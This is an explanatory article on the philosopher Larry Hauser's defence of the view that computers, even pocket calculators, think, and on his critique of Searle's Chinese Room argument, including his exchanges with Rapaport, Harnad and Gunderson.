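# Larry Hauser, philosopher of mind and critic of the Chinese Room argument

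## Who is Larry Hauser, and what has he written?

Larry Hauser is an American philosopher of mind who has written mainly about whether computers think. He thinks even ordinary computers already do. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) attributes mental properties to "even lowly pocket calculators". He takes everyday descriptions of computers to be literally true, such as that a calculator works out that 7 + 5 is 12, or that a desktop machine detects keypresses, recognizes commands and tries to get its printer ready.

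Larry Hauser thinks there is decent evidence that computers think and that the arguments against this are terrible. He came to this view partly by opposing John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who devised the Chinese Room argument. It is probably the best-known argument against thinking machines, and Hauser's main example of a terrible one. Most of his writing is hard to understand without knowing it. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on the argument at Michigan State University and returned to it in a journal article, a book chapter and two reference articles.

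### The Chinese Room experiment

Searle published the argument in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980, alongside comments by 27 researchers and his replies to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers in the late 1970s had begun to say that their programs understood English sentences, and Searle learned of Roger Schank's work at Yale. Schank and Robert Abelson had described a program, the Script Applier Mechanism (SAM), that answered questions about stories using a "script", a store of background information. To consider whether programs like SAM understood the stories, Searle tested the theory of mind behind the claim by imagining himself doing whatever would be enough for understanding according to that theory.

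*Chinese Room Argument*, Hauser's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, closely retells Searle's thought experiment. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He also has a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols purely by shape, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means. A third batch comes with more English instructions, which tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. In their terms, the English rules are the program, and the shapes he hands back are the answers. After a while he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

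Searle later gave a shorter version in which the person in the room uses boxes of symbols and a book of instructions to pass the Turing test for understanding Chinese. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed the test in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human, and Turing thought we should count the machine as intelligent if the questioner cannot tell which is which.

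From the outside, then, the room seems to contain someone who understands Chinese. Searle thinks it obvious that he would understand none of it. Yet in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and the computer has nothing that he lacks. So if running the program does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it does not give the computer one either. Nothing in the story depends on the details of Schank's software, so Searle extends the result to any program and to any mental state a program might seem to produce. In his view, even a better program would only simulate understanding.

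Searle had already presented the argument at several universities, and in the article he answers the main objections he met there, often by changing the thought experiment. Some critics said the man was only one part of a larger system and that the system as a whole understood. Searle had the man memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him. Others thought the symbols needed a connection to the world, so Searle put the room inside a robot, where some of the incoming symbols come from a television camera and some of the outgoing ones move the robot's arms and legs. A third group proposed a program that simulated the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the paper with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and gave the man a list of valves to open and close. He concluded in each case that the man still understands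 no Chinese, and in the last case that the pipes don't either.

Others had imagined a person working as a computer before Searle did. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that would let a person play chess without knowing the game. In a 1961 Soviet story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium passed binary numbers to their neighbors for four hours and learned the next day that they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such thought experiments back to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Searle imagined himself as the operator and asked what he would understand.

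### The terms of the dispute

Searle explains the result by distinguishing syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) from semantics (what the symbols mean). The man in the room has the syntax, since he can tell the characters apart and knows which to hand back when, but he has no idea what any of them means. Searle holds that no amount of syntax is enough for semantics, and that a computer running a program has only syntax. In 1984 he began to supplement the thought experiment with a formal derivation from numbered axioms about programs, minds, syntax and semantics. Hauser pays at least as much attention to this derivation as to the thought experiment.

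Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which covers much more than intending to do a thing. A belief about rain has it, and so does a wish for chocolate or a thought about Harry Potter, who does not exist. Searle objects that a computer's symbols are not about anything for the computer itself.

An obvious objection is that Chinese characters mean something no matter who manipulates them. Searle answered that written characters have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who read and write them, while minds have intrinsic intentionality. He ties intrinsic intentionality to consciousness, and his later statements of the argument refer to consciousness as well as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift, because someone could hold that a program produces understanding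 without producing consciousness.

"Strong AI" and "weak AI" are also Searle's terms. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and can literally understand things. Weak AI is the view that the computer only simulates thinking, though the simulation may be useful to psychologists, as a simulated storm is useful to meteorologists. Searle did not object to weak AI.

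Searle did not always define strong AI the same way, however. Elsewhere in the 1980 article, he defines it as the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. Philosophers call this view computationalism, and it is a much stronger claim, since someone could believe that a computer understands Chinese without having an opinion on what understanding consists in. Hauser emphasizes this difference in nearly everything he has written on Searle.

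The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that well over a hundred articles on the Chinese Room argument had been published by the mid-1990s, and the computer scientist Pat Hayes joked that cognitive science could be defined as the project of refuting it. Hauser joined the debate in the argument's second decade.

### Career and publications

On 27 April 1991 Hauser gave a paper in Chicago at a meeting of the Central Division of the American Philosophical Association. He asked why his pocket calculator, which he named Cal, should not count as a thinking thing, since it calculates and calculating is a kind of thinking. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, commented on the paper. He granted that calculators think in a weak sense of the word, but found that sense unexciting and denied that they think in any stronger one. Hauser replied at the same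 session. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005), a report, contains all three pieces and lists Hauser in the philosophy department at Michigan State.

*Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of AI and cognitive science, published the exchange in 1993, including Hauser's calculator essay and his reply to Rapaport, "The Sense of 'Thinking'". Hauser's third paper, *Reaping the Whirlwind*, followed in the same volume that May. It replied to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who wanted to toughen the Turing test by requiring a machine to match human beings in sensing and moving about as well as in conversation. Hauser (1993) found Harnad's reasons for the tougher test unconvincing. He also thought it conflicted with Harnad's own view that no test of behavior gives even probable grounds for crediting something with thought.

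Hauser's dissertation, "Searle's Chinese Box: The Chinese Room Argument and Artificial Intelligence", dates from the same year. Herbert Hendry directed it, and Richard Hall, Joseph Hanna, Mark Risjord and Winston Wilkinson were also on the committee. In the fourth chapter, Hauser defends "naive AI", his name for the view that when a computer does something that looks intelligent, we should take the appearance at face value unless someone gives a good argument against it.

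Hauser published two papers in *Behavior and Philosophy* in 1994, "Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence" and "Propositional Actitudes: Reply to Gunderson". He lists both among the writings that bear on naive AI. On 20 May 1994 he presented an early version of his main article on Searle to the philosophy faculty at Western Michigan University. In February 1996 he posted a message about the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" to an AI discussion group on Usenet, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, replied the next day. Minsky's impression was that people say "weak AI" when a machine can do anything except be "really intelligent".

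Hauser's main article, "Searle's Chinese Box: Debunking the Chinese Room Argument", grew out of his dissertation and appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 1997. In its 28 pages, Hauser argues that Searle's argument does not count against the claim that computers think, and that it fails even against computationalism. The dissertation had called the claim that computers do think "Strong AI proper". A reviewer for the journal found that term odd, and the article uses "Actual AI" instead. Hauser deposited a copy of the article in an open online archive on 24 February 1998.

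Hauser returned to the Turing test in *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), again in *Minds and Machines*. Turing had predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, computers would play his imitation game well enough to fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes, and that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Writing well before today's chatbots, Hauser judged the first prediction a flat failure and the second a success in practice. He took that success as evidence that computers already think in some manner.

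Hauser then wrote a chapter on Searle, *Nixin' goes to china* (2002), for *Views into the Chinese Room*, a collection of new essays that John Preston and Mark Bishop edited for Oxford University Press. By then Searle was saying that people misunderstood him if they thought he had ever aimed the argument at the claim that computers can think. Hauser's chapter examines the argument's remaining target, computationalism, and finds the argument ineffective there too. In a review of the collection, Rapaport approvingly used the chapter's point that a person can understand something without feeling that they do.

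Hauser's other writings on the subject are reference articles. His undated entry in the Field Guide to the Philosophy of Mind, *Searle's chinese room argument*, opens in almost the same words as his article on the argument for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online reference work. He also wrote that encyclopedia's general entry on machine thought, *Artificial Intelligence*. It is undated too, but its bibliography includes a book from 2003, so the current text dates from 2003 or later.

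Both Internet Encyclopedia articles list his affiliation as Alma College, in Michigan. No CV, college page or course catalogue found so far dates his posts or courses there.

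## Why does Hauser say that a pocket calculator thinks?

Hauser's argument about his calculator, Cal, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Hauser considers both premises obvious, though most people would reject the conclusion that calculators think. We all say that calculators add, subtract, multiply and divide, and he regards calculation as a paradigm case of thinking. In his essay in the exchange with Rapaport, he looks for ways to avoid the conclusion and finds that each requires giving up too much.

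In his reply to Rapaport, Hauser defines "thinking" as having at least one mental property, which could be perceptual, like seeing or detecting, cognitive, like knowing or calculating, or a matter of wanting or seeking something. By "calculating" he means doing arithmetic, including percentages and square roots. The first premise means that whatever calculates thinks, which doesn't imply the converse. His cat, Mary Jane, thinks, because she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, but she can't add.

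Descartes denied that any animal has a mind, partly because he saw no way to grant minds to some animals and not to all, and he couldn't believe that oysters and sponges have them. Hauser suspects that people resist his conclusion out of a similar worry that if even a calculator has one mental ability, it's hard to say where to stop. He also finds it odd that philosophers used to deny animals minds because animals couldn't do things like mathematics, while many now deny machines minds because machines lack emotions and sense perception, which animals have.

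### The other-minds test

The argument is valid as long as each word keeps the same meaning throughout. A critic can therefore say that "calculates" means one thing for people and another for Cal, because Cal lacks something that real calculation requires. Hauser considers four candidates for what Cal lacks: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. He insists that we apply any such standard to people as well as machines. A standard is bad if people fail it, or if we could never find out whether they pass.

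One objection is that Cal isn't really calculating unless it is conscious, that is, unless there is something it is like for Cal to calculate. Hauser replies that none of us can check this in anyone else, so if we used consciousness to decide what thinks, each of us ought to doubt that other people think. We don't doubt it, and we shouldn't, so we must be deciding in some other way. Searle had dismissed this kind of reply in 1980 as an attempt to "feign anesthesia". Hauser answers that he is only asking critics to be consistent, not pretending to have no experiences.

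In his reply to Harnad, Hauser considers the natural response that other people are probably conscious as I am because they have brains like mine. He finds it weak because it generalizes from a single case. Even if I know that I need my brain to think, I don't know that having a human brain is enough. Searle is in an especially bad position to use this argument, because the man in the Chinese Room has a human brain and, according to Searle, behaves just like someone who understands Chinese while understanding none.

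Still, Hauser's reply is about how we find out that something thinks, while the critic's claim was about what thinking is. Someone could hold that thinking has to be conscious, and that behavior is good evidence of consciousness in a human but poor evidence in a calculator, which works differently and does very little. Hauser would have to show that treating the evidence differently is arbitrary, and his doubts about arguing from one's own case only partly show this.

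The objection that computers lack autonomy because they "can only do what we tell them" does worse under Hauser's test. If we know by introspection that we are free, we can't know it of anyone else, and if introspection isn't good evidence of freedom, we can't be sure that we are free ourselves. The critic also has to show that some human acts are free in a strong sense and that no act of a computer ever could be, and Hauser has no idea how anyone would do that. He is far more certain that he has beliefs than that he has this sort of free will. Rapaport agreed, and added that calculators do things nobody deliberately programmed into them. On many models, you can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly, which the instructions often don't mention.

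### Meaning and unity

Hauser takes intentionality and unity more seriously. Searle's complaint about intentionality is that a computer's symbols aren't about anything for the computer itself, but Hauser suspects that this is the objection from consciousness again. When Hauser works out that 2 + 9 is 11, he has a conscious experience of doing so, and perhaps Cal has none. If that is the only difference, Searle has added nothing to the earlier objection. To make a separate one, a critic has to name an observable feature that meaningful thought has and mere symbol handling lacks.

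The American philosopher Fred Dretske had tried to do this in 1985. In his view, signs have meaning for us because they are causally connected to the things they signify. The sight or sound of a dog can prompt my belief that dogs are animals. A computer can store the same information as a line of code, but no dog has played any part in causing it to be there.

Hauser objects that this would make many people's words meaningless to them too. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a color, and that colors are qualities sighted people see. If Dretske were right, most of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant something to her readers but little or nothing to her, because she was deaf and blind. Hauser finds this absurd. He allows that a person may need some perceptual contact with the world before any of their words mean anything, but Keller's case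 suggests to him that they need much less than Dretske requires.

Dretske's case is even weaker for numerals, because nobody can see or touch the number two. Hauser thinks the best Dretske could say is that a thing means two by "2" only if it can use the numeral to count pairs of things. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count their breaths, or how many times they carried a digit while adding in their head. Hauser argues that if that is enough, Cal qualifies too, because it counts key presses and repetitions of its internal loops.

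Rapaport pointed out that a pocket calculator can't count its key presses or loops. He preferred a reply he credited to the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro, which is that Cal links the numerals on its buttons and display with numbers, which are data structures in its wiring, and the operation signs with operations it carries out. This fixes the factual mistake, but someone who agrees with Dretske will ask what connects those data structures with anything outside the calculator. Rapaport admitted that the data structures are arguably just more numerals.

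Hauser concedes that the objection from unity, unlike the others, seems to exclude Cal without excluding any people. The worry is that calculating is the only remotely mental thing Cal does, and perhaps nothing can have one mental ability without many others connected to it. In reply, he imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to do the same arithmetic as Cal by the same procedure. It would be strange to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things. Dretske himself had remarked that we don't think people are incapable of love just because they can't do calculus. Hauser wants the critic to say which other abilities a thing needs before it can calculate, how many, and above all why.

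Cal needn't add the way people usually do, either. Hauser thinks it is enough that a person could follow Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating by doing so. This step won't persuade anyone who already agrees with Searle, who uses the same kind of case to show that a machine understands nothing. If the person were shuffling binary symbols without knowing that they stood for numbers, Searle would say that no calculating was going on.

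### Rapaport's two senses of "thinking"

Rapaport wrote that he first thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but that his colleagues then convinced him Hauser was right. In his comments, *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), he tries to account for both reactions. He has no doubt that Cal calculates, since he thinks anything that carries out an arithmetic procedure does, but he questions whether calculating is thinking.

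Rapaport says that to think, in a minimal sense, is to exhibit at least one mental ability. Cal thinks in this sense, but he finds that about as unexciting as the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts. To think in a maximal sense is to exhibit all or most mental abilities, roughly what it would take to pass the Turing test. He thinks the objections from intentionality and unity show that Cal doesn't think in this sense. Cal doesn't know what adding is or what the number 1 is, and it can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer. An ordinary PC doesn't think in this sense either, because its programs are unconnected. Rapaport does hold, however, that a computer running a suitable AI program and passing the Turing test could be said to think.

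Rapaport also objected to Hauser's use of definitions. Hauser had cited Descartes, who describes a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and perceives, and a dictionary with a similar list. Rapaport takes such lists to mean that a thinking thing must do everything on them, while Hauser takes one item to be enough. Ordinary English seems to support Hauser, since a man deciding what to have for lunch is thinking even if he isn't doing anything else on the list. But unlike Cal, that man is able to do the other things.

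Rapaport asks how little a thing can do and still think in the minimal sense, and he imagines a series of ever simpler calculators. Cal Jr. can only add. MiniCal can only add 2 and 3. MicroCal, a joke he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a piece of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". He then asks about a book of mathematical tables, the printed text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia.

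Rapaport thinks that Hauser, to be consistent, has to accept MiniCal as a thinker. He is tempted to say that we cross a boundary somewhere further along, and suggests that it separates physical devices running programs from static things like texts. Hauser later adopted this distinction for his own case against Searle and credited Rapaport with impressing it on him. It gives him a principled reason to exclude the cardboard, which doesn't do anything. But it still counts a machine that can only add 2 and 3 as a thinker, and such a machine need hardly be more complicated than a doorbell.

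Hauser denied that "thinking" has two senses. He argued that he has more mental properties than his cat but has them in the same sense, just as Lake Michigan contains more water than a drinking glass but contains it in the same sense. Rapaport had himself described a spectrum with humans at one end and calculators nearer the other, and Hauser replied that differences of degree fit badly with a difference of meaning. He also cited Searle's principle, stated in another context, that anyone who calls a sentence ambiguous has the burden of proving it. He added that if thinking as we do means being able to pass the Turing test, no cat, dog or chimpanzee thinks as we do.

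Hauser answers the charge that the minimal claim is dull by pointing out that Searle and Dretske both deny the claim. They hold that calculators don't really add and have no mental abilities at all. Hauser finds this as amazing as Descartes's denial that cats really see and hear.

Rapaport therefore grants what Hauser set out to prove, since Hauser had said he wasn't claiming that Cal is a unified, conscious or autonomous self. Hauser's argument about the word is also stronger than Rapaport's, because Rapaport gives no independent reason to think the word is ambiguous. Hauser's comparison with water is less convincing, because it assumes that one mental ability on its own is a small amount of what people have a lot of. Someone who thinks abilities count as mental only when they work together will reject this, just as they would deny that one person kicking a ball is a very small football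 match. Rapaport never seriously challenges the premise that Cal calculates, which Searle rejects, so its defense rests mainly on Hauser's replies to the four objections.

### Naive AI

Hauser extends the case of Cal to computers in general with Naive AI, the view that we should take a computer's seemingly intelligent behavior at face value unless someone gives a good argument against doing so. He thinks nobody has. The case of Cal supports both claims, because calculating is one of the most natural things to say that a machine does, and the four objections are among the most common reasons for taking it back. If one of them succeeded against Cal, it would probably succeed against much else that Hauser says about computers. Naive AI doesn't depend on computationalism or any other theory of what thinking is.

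Hauser's argument depends on taking single performances as evidence of thinking, and much of his dispute with Harnad over the Total Turing Test was about this. The test requires a machine to do everything people can do. Hauser replied that nobody uses such a demanding test in ordinary life. We say that a dog wants to go out, or that an operating system detected a keypress, because we have seen it do the relevant thing. As a requirement for having a mind, Harnad's test would exclude every other animal, and it might exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralyzed. Harnad answered the example of blind people by saying that researchers should model the normal case first. Hauser doubts that there is a normal case, because no individual can do most of what people can do, and we all have a poor sense of smell compared with dogs.

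Harnad also conjectured that the ability to use language depends on abilities to sense and move. Hauser argued that this doesn't support Harnad's case for the tougher test. If the conjecture is true, a test of language alone already tests for the other abilities, so the tougher test is unnecessary. If it's false, a machine could fail the tougher test and still have a full command of language.

Harnad, however, accepted that he has no evidence that anyone else has a mind. Hauser thinks this conclusion is so implausible that we should give up the standard that leads to it, and most people would agree with him. But Hauser's test has force only for people who refuse to be skeptics about other minds.

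Another objection to naive AI is that we speak metaphorically when we describe computers in mental terms. Searle took this view, and warned that otherwise we would have to say that water literally tries to find the easiest way downhill. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that we already know how to tell literal descriptions from metaphorical ones. "DOS recognized the print command" sounds literal, while "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me" doesn't. DOS behaves very much like something that recognizes commands and hardly at all like something that hates.

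In the same paper, Hauser takes up Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if I subtract the fact that my arm went up from the fact that I raised it. Searle answered that what is left is my intention. Hauser observes that we make the same distinction for robots. A technician can lift a robot's arm, a short circuit can make it jerk upward, or the robot can raise it. So either robots have intentions, or intention isn't what separates an action from a mere movement.

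Hauser thinks we can even distinguish what a machine does on purpose from what it does by accident. His printer is east of his computer, so when the computer initializes the printer, it also sends electric signals east. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still initialize it. He concludes that the computer's aim is to initialize the printer, and that sending signals east is a side effect. A skeptic could say that the aim belongs to the programmer. Hauser answers that which program is running depends on the state of the computer itself. That's true, but it doesn't quite settle whose aim the program serves.

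In *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots* (1994), Keith Gunderson, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, agreed with Hauser, against Searle, that such machines really do act, detect and calculate. But he thought it intuitively clear that they aren't conscious, and concluded that acts of these kinds need not be mental. Applied to Cal, this means the calculator does calculate, but calculating isn't always thinking. This position is more awkward for Hauser than Searle's because Gunderson doesn't have to say that "calculates" is ambiguous or that our everyday descriptions of computers are false.

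In *Propositional Actitudes*, Hauser (1994) replied that what the machines do is still a reason to credit them with mental properties. He thought claims about consciousness were too hard to test, and too poorly connected with theory, to outweigh that reason. He had never claimed that Cal is conscious, so his remaining disagreement with Gunderson was about whether a calculation can be a thought if nobody is conscious of it.

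## Why does Hauser think the Chinese Room argument fails?

Naive AI is defensible only if nobody has a good argument against it, and many people think Searle's Chinese Room argument is one. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser argues that Searle's real target is a theory of what thinking is, so computers might think even if the argument succeeded. He also argues that the argument doesn't refute that theory.

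### Three claims about computers

Hauser distinguishes three claims that he thinks Searle conflates. Actual AI is the claim that some computers already think. Possible AI is the claim that they can think or someday will. Computationalism is a theory of what thinking is, and it implies that anything running the right program would think in any conceivable circumstances.

Computationalism can be false even if computers think. Hauser points out that beheading someone is enough to kill them, although the idea of a person surviving it isn't contradictory. In the same way, running a suitable program might in fact make a computer think, even if something could conceivably run the program without thinking. Hauser thinks Searle could show at most that such a case is conceivable.

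Hauser thinks Searle's labels hide the gap, because they suggest an argument like this:

1. Either strong AI or weak AI is true.
2. Strong AI is false, because of the Chinese Room argument.
3. So weak AI is true, and computers only simulate thinking.

The first premise is plausible if "strong AI" means Actual AI, since a computer that seems to think either thinks or only simulates thinking. But the Chinese Room argument supports the second premise only if "strong AI" means computationalism. If the term has the same meaning in both premises, one of them loses its support.

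A reviewer for the journal complained that this was unfair, because Searle allows that machines can think and denies only that they can do it by running formal programs. Searle had written in 1980, in a passage Hauser quotes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that his objections applied only to the "precise, well defined thesis" that mental processes are computational. Hauser replied that Searle began the same article by targeting the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states, and that Searle went on to say that Schank's program understood nothing. In 1990 Searle allowed that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, but he also wrote that AI was scientifically "out of the question". Hauser says that Searle's wording invites the faulty inference and that many readers have made it, but he doesn't claim to know whether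 Searle himself did.

These quotations show that Searle was arguing against existing computers, but not that he had no argument against them. His original comparison between the man in the room and a computer running the same program is about actual machines and doesn't depend on the dilemma. But it assumes that the computer's physical workings contribute nothing to understanding, which Hauser sees no reason to grant.

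Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Stuart Eisenstadt drew a similar distinction in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that Searle had refuted the thesis that a program able to pass the Turing test must understand, but thought he had not refuted the thesis that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding.

### The causal powers of brains

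Searle takes it as an axiom that brains cause minds, and infers that any other system that can cause minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Hauser suspects that many readers then add that no existing computer has such powers, and conclude that no existing computer thinks. Lawrence Carleton had suggested in 1984 that Searle implicitly reasoned this way.

Hauser objects that "equivalent" is ambiguous. If it means equally able to cause minds, Searle's inference is trivially correct, but nobody can then assume computers lack such powers, because that is the question in dispute. If it means equivalent in every respect, computers obviously lack such powers, but the inference fails. Hauser compares the inference to arguing that because atomic bombs kill people, only something as powerful as an atomic bomb can, so dynamite can't.

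Kenneth MacQueen accused Searle of the same error in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1990. Searle (1990) replied in *The causal powers of the brain* that he wasn't treating conditions that are sufficient for a mind as necessary for one, and that he meant only the power to cause minds. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he also denied holding that computers can't be conscious because they are made of transistors rather than neurons. Hauser answers that on this reading Searle has given no reason to think that computers lack minds. He also wonders why Searle wrote "at least", since a thing either can cause a mind or can't. Searle's reading clears him of the fallacy, but it also means that this part of the derivation doesn't count against AI.

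Perhaps "equivalent" means something in between, such as equivalent in the respects that matter for thinking. Searle compared brains with engines, arguing that if a petrol engine drives his car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power. Hauser accepts the comparison for the sake of argument and supposes that scientists trace the brain's power to think to its chemistry, as engineers trace a petrol engine's horsepower to its cylinder size and compression ratio. An electric motor has no cylinders, but it produces horsepower through electromagnetic properties that make no difference to a petrol engine's power. A computer might likewise think by electrical switching even if switching has nothing to do with how brains think.

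So we can't conclude that computers don't think just because they lack whatever makes brains think. But the comparison with motors gives no reason to believe that they do think. We can measure a motor's horsepower without settling any philosophical dispute, and we have no such measure of thought.

### Searle's derivation

The part of the derivation that concerns computationalism has three axioms and a conclusion. Hauser takes them from Searle's 1990 article in *Scientific American*. In slightly plainer words, they are:

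- **A1.** A program is something formal, or syntactic.
- **A2.** A mind has contents that mean something, so it has semantics.
- **A3.** Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
- **C1.** So a program neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

Hauser first translates the argument into elementary logic. P stands for being a program, F for being formal, S for having semantics (meaning), and M for being a mind. "Program" here covers only the programs that computationalists think are enough for a mind.

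- **A1.** Every program is formal: ∀x(Px → Fx).
- **A2.** Every mind has meaning: ∀x(Mx → Sx).
- **A3.** Not everything formal has meaning: ¬∀x(Fx → Sx).
- **C1.** So not every program is a mind: ¬∀x(Px → Mx).

This version is invalid. Imagine a world with just two items. Alpha is a program of the right kind that has meaning and is a mind. Beta is an uninterpreted calculus, a set of logic-class symbols and rules that nobody has given any meaning.

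| | Program | Formal | Has meaning | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beta | no | yes | no | no |

All three axioms are true in this world. Alpha, the only program, is formal. It is also the only mind, and it has meaning. Beta is formal but has no meaning. The conclusion is false, however, because the only program is a mind. A3 guarantees that some formal things lack meaning, but not that any of them are programs.

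Searle could close the gap by claiming that nothing formal has meaning, but that is plainly false, since any written sentence has both a form and a meaning. Hauser's translation also leaves out the words "by itself", and Searle had explained that C1 concerns what is possible. He meant that something could run a program without being a mind. So Hauser offers a second version, about properties and necessity:

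- **A1.** Being a program is a formal property.
- **A2.** Necessarily, every mind has meaning.
- **A3.** No formal property necessarily brings meaning with it.
- **C1.** So being a program doesn't necessarily bring a mind with it.

This version is valid. A3 now applies to the property of being a program, so there could be a program without meaning. By A2, whatever lacks meaning isn't a mind. So there could be a program that isn't a mind.

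### Is a running program purely formal?

Hauser rejects A1 in the second version. Nobody thinks that a program stored on a disk has a mind. Only running programs are candidates, and here he uses Rapaport's boundary between running and static systems. But a stored program and a running one have the same form, just as two printed copies of "Ed ate" do, so the difference between them isn't formal. Being a running program therefore isn't a purely formal property. It also involves events that happen in time and cause one another.

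Hauser thinks this also answers Searle's objection to the robot reply. Searle said that anyone who appeals to causal connections with the world concedes that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. Hauser argues that if running a program already involves causes, computationalists can appeal to further causes without giving up their theory.

Searle could, however, restate the premise. Rapaport quotes him in 2002 referring to the syntactical processes of the "implemented computer program". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2010 passage in which he observes that two systems can implement the same program whatever their physical makeup. The revised A1 would be that being a running program depends only on form and on something carrying out the steps, in whatever material. This seems true, and it covers the case of the program on the disk.

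To keep the argument valid, Searle must also change A3 to say that form plus execution never guarantees meaning. A computationalist will deny this, and an uninterpreted calculus on a blackboard doesn't support it, because nothing is executing the calculus. David Chalmers parodied this kind of step by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and so following a recipe isn't enough to make a crumbly cake. A defender of Searle could answer that a recipe specifies its ingredients, while a program can run on silicon or water pipes. That makes the new A3 more plausible, but to establish it, Searle needs the Chinese Room experiment, in which somebody does carry out the program's steps.

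### What does the experiment add?

In Searle's story, the man in the room is running a program of the right kind. If he really doesn't understand what the symbols mean, then running such a program isn't enough for meaning. Since minds have meaning (A2), it isn't enough for a mind either (C1). Hauser points out that this argument doesn't need A3, even though people usually take the experiment to support it. He also complains that the experiment and A3 are used to support each other, or as he puts it, "Each takes in the other's laundry." When critics challenge the experiment, Searle says that it rests on A3, which he calls a simple logical truth.

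Hauser doubts that anyone could do what Searle imagines. The man would be far too slow to hold a conversation using paper and a rulebook. If he memorized the program and ran it in his head, he would almost certainly make mistakes that crashed it or turned its answers into nonsense. James Moor had argued similarly in 1988.

Hauser explains in a note why this isn't enough. Computationalism, as he defines it, covers every conceivable case, so its defenders can't dismiss a case just because it would break the laws of nature. He therefore needs the stronger claim that no human could run the program even in principle, and he says only that this is probably true. Philosophers also disagree about how much speed matters. Daniel Dennett thinks it is essential to intelligence, while Tim Maudlin thinks an extremely slow system can still think.

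Hauser has a better objection to trusting the man's sense that he doesn't understand. He suspects that someone who ran the program in his head well enough to converse in Chinese would come to know what the symbols meant. Even if the man felt that he understood nothing, he might understand unconsciously. Normally, when someone knows no Chinese, both they and everyone else can tell. In Searle's story, how the man feels conflicts with how he behaves, and Searle trusts the feeling. Behaviorists, who explain mental states in terms of behavior, and computationalists have no reason to do the same. Hauser concludes that Searle has assumed that thought is conscious experience, when a fair experiment would decide between that theory and its rivals.

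In his review of the 2002 collection, Rapaport took Hauser's side and compared the man in the room to a beginner in a foreign language who laboriously works out each reply. The beginner might deny understanding the language while a native speaker says that he does, and Rapaport thinks the native speaker's judgment should prevail. But a beginner usually knows what some of the words mean, whereas the man in the room couldn't tell us in English what the Chinese story was about. That inability is evidence that he doesn't understand, in addition to his private feeling, which Hauser's objection suggests is the only evidence. Hauser would have to say that the man understands Chinese but can't use that understanding when he speaks English.

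Hauser uses an example from Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing to show that people can do intellectual work without knowing it. During the Second World War, Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, deciphered German naval messages by following procedures that Turing had devised. They didn't know what the work was for, and machines called bombes later took it over. Turing thought that the Wrens and the machines were both really deciphering, and so doing something intellectual without being aware of it. Similarly, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied people who made logical deductions without knowing what the symbols meant, and treated these as real deductions. Searle could accept all this, however, because deciphering a message in German didn't make a Wren understand German.

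Searle denied that his experiment depends on introspection. In 1988 he wrote that it reminds us of a conceptual truth, that manipulating the symbols of a language is different from understanding what they mean. Hauser answers that this doesn't settle the matter, because running programs aren't purely syntactic. He adds that any doubt about the meaning of a computer's symbols applies to people's words too. In practice, nobody doubts that "cherry" in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet refers to cherries, as it does when the farmer says it. In theory, philosophers such as W. V. O. Quine have argued that the evidence never fixes exactly what anyone's words refer to, which is as much a problem for the farmer's words as for the spreadsheet's.

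The obvious reply is that the spreadsheet's intentionality is only derived from the farmer's. Hauser responds that a fire lit from another fire is the same kind of thing as one started by lightning. But a fire keeps burning after the one that lit it has gone out, whereas Searle would deny that the entries are still about cherries once nobody is left to interpret them.

### Why did believers in AI take the argument seriously?

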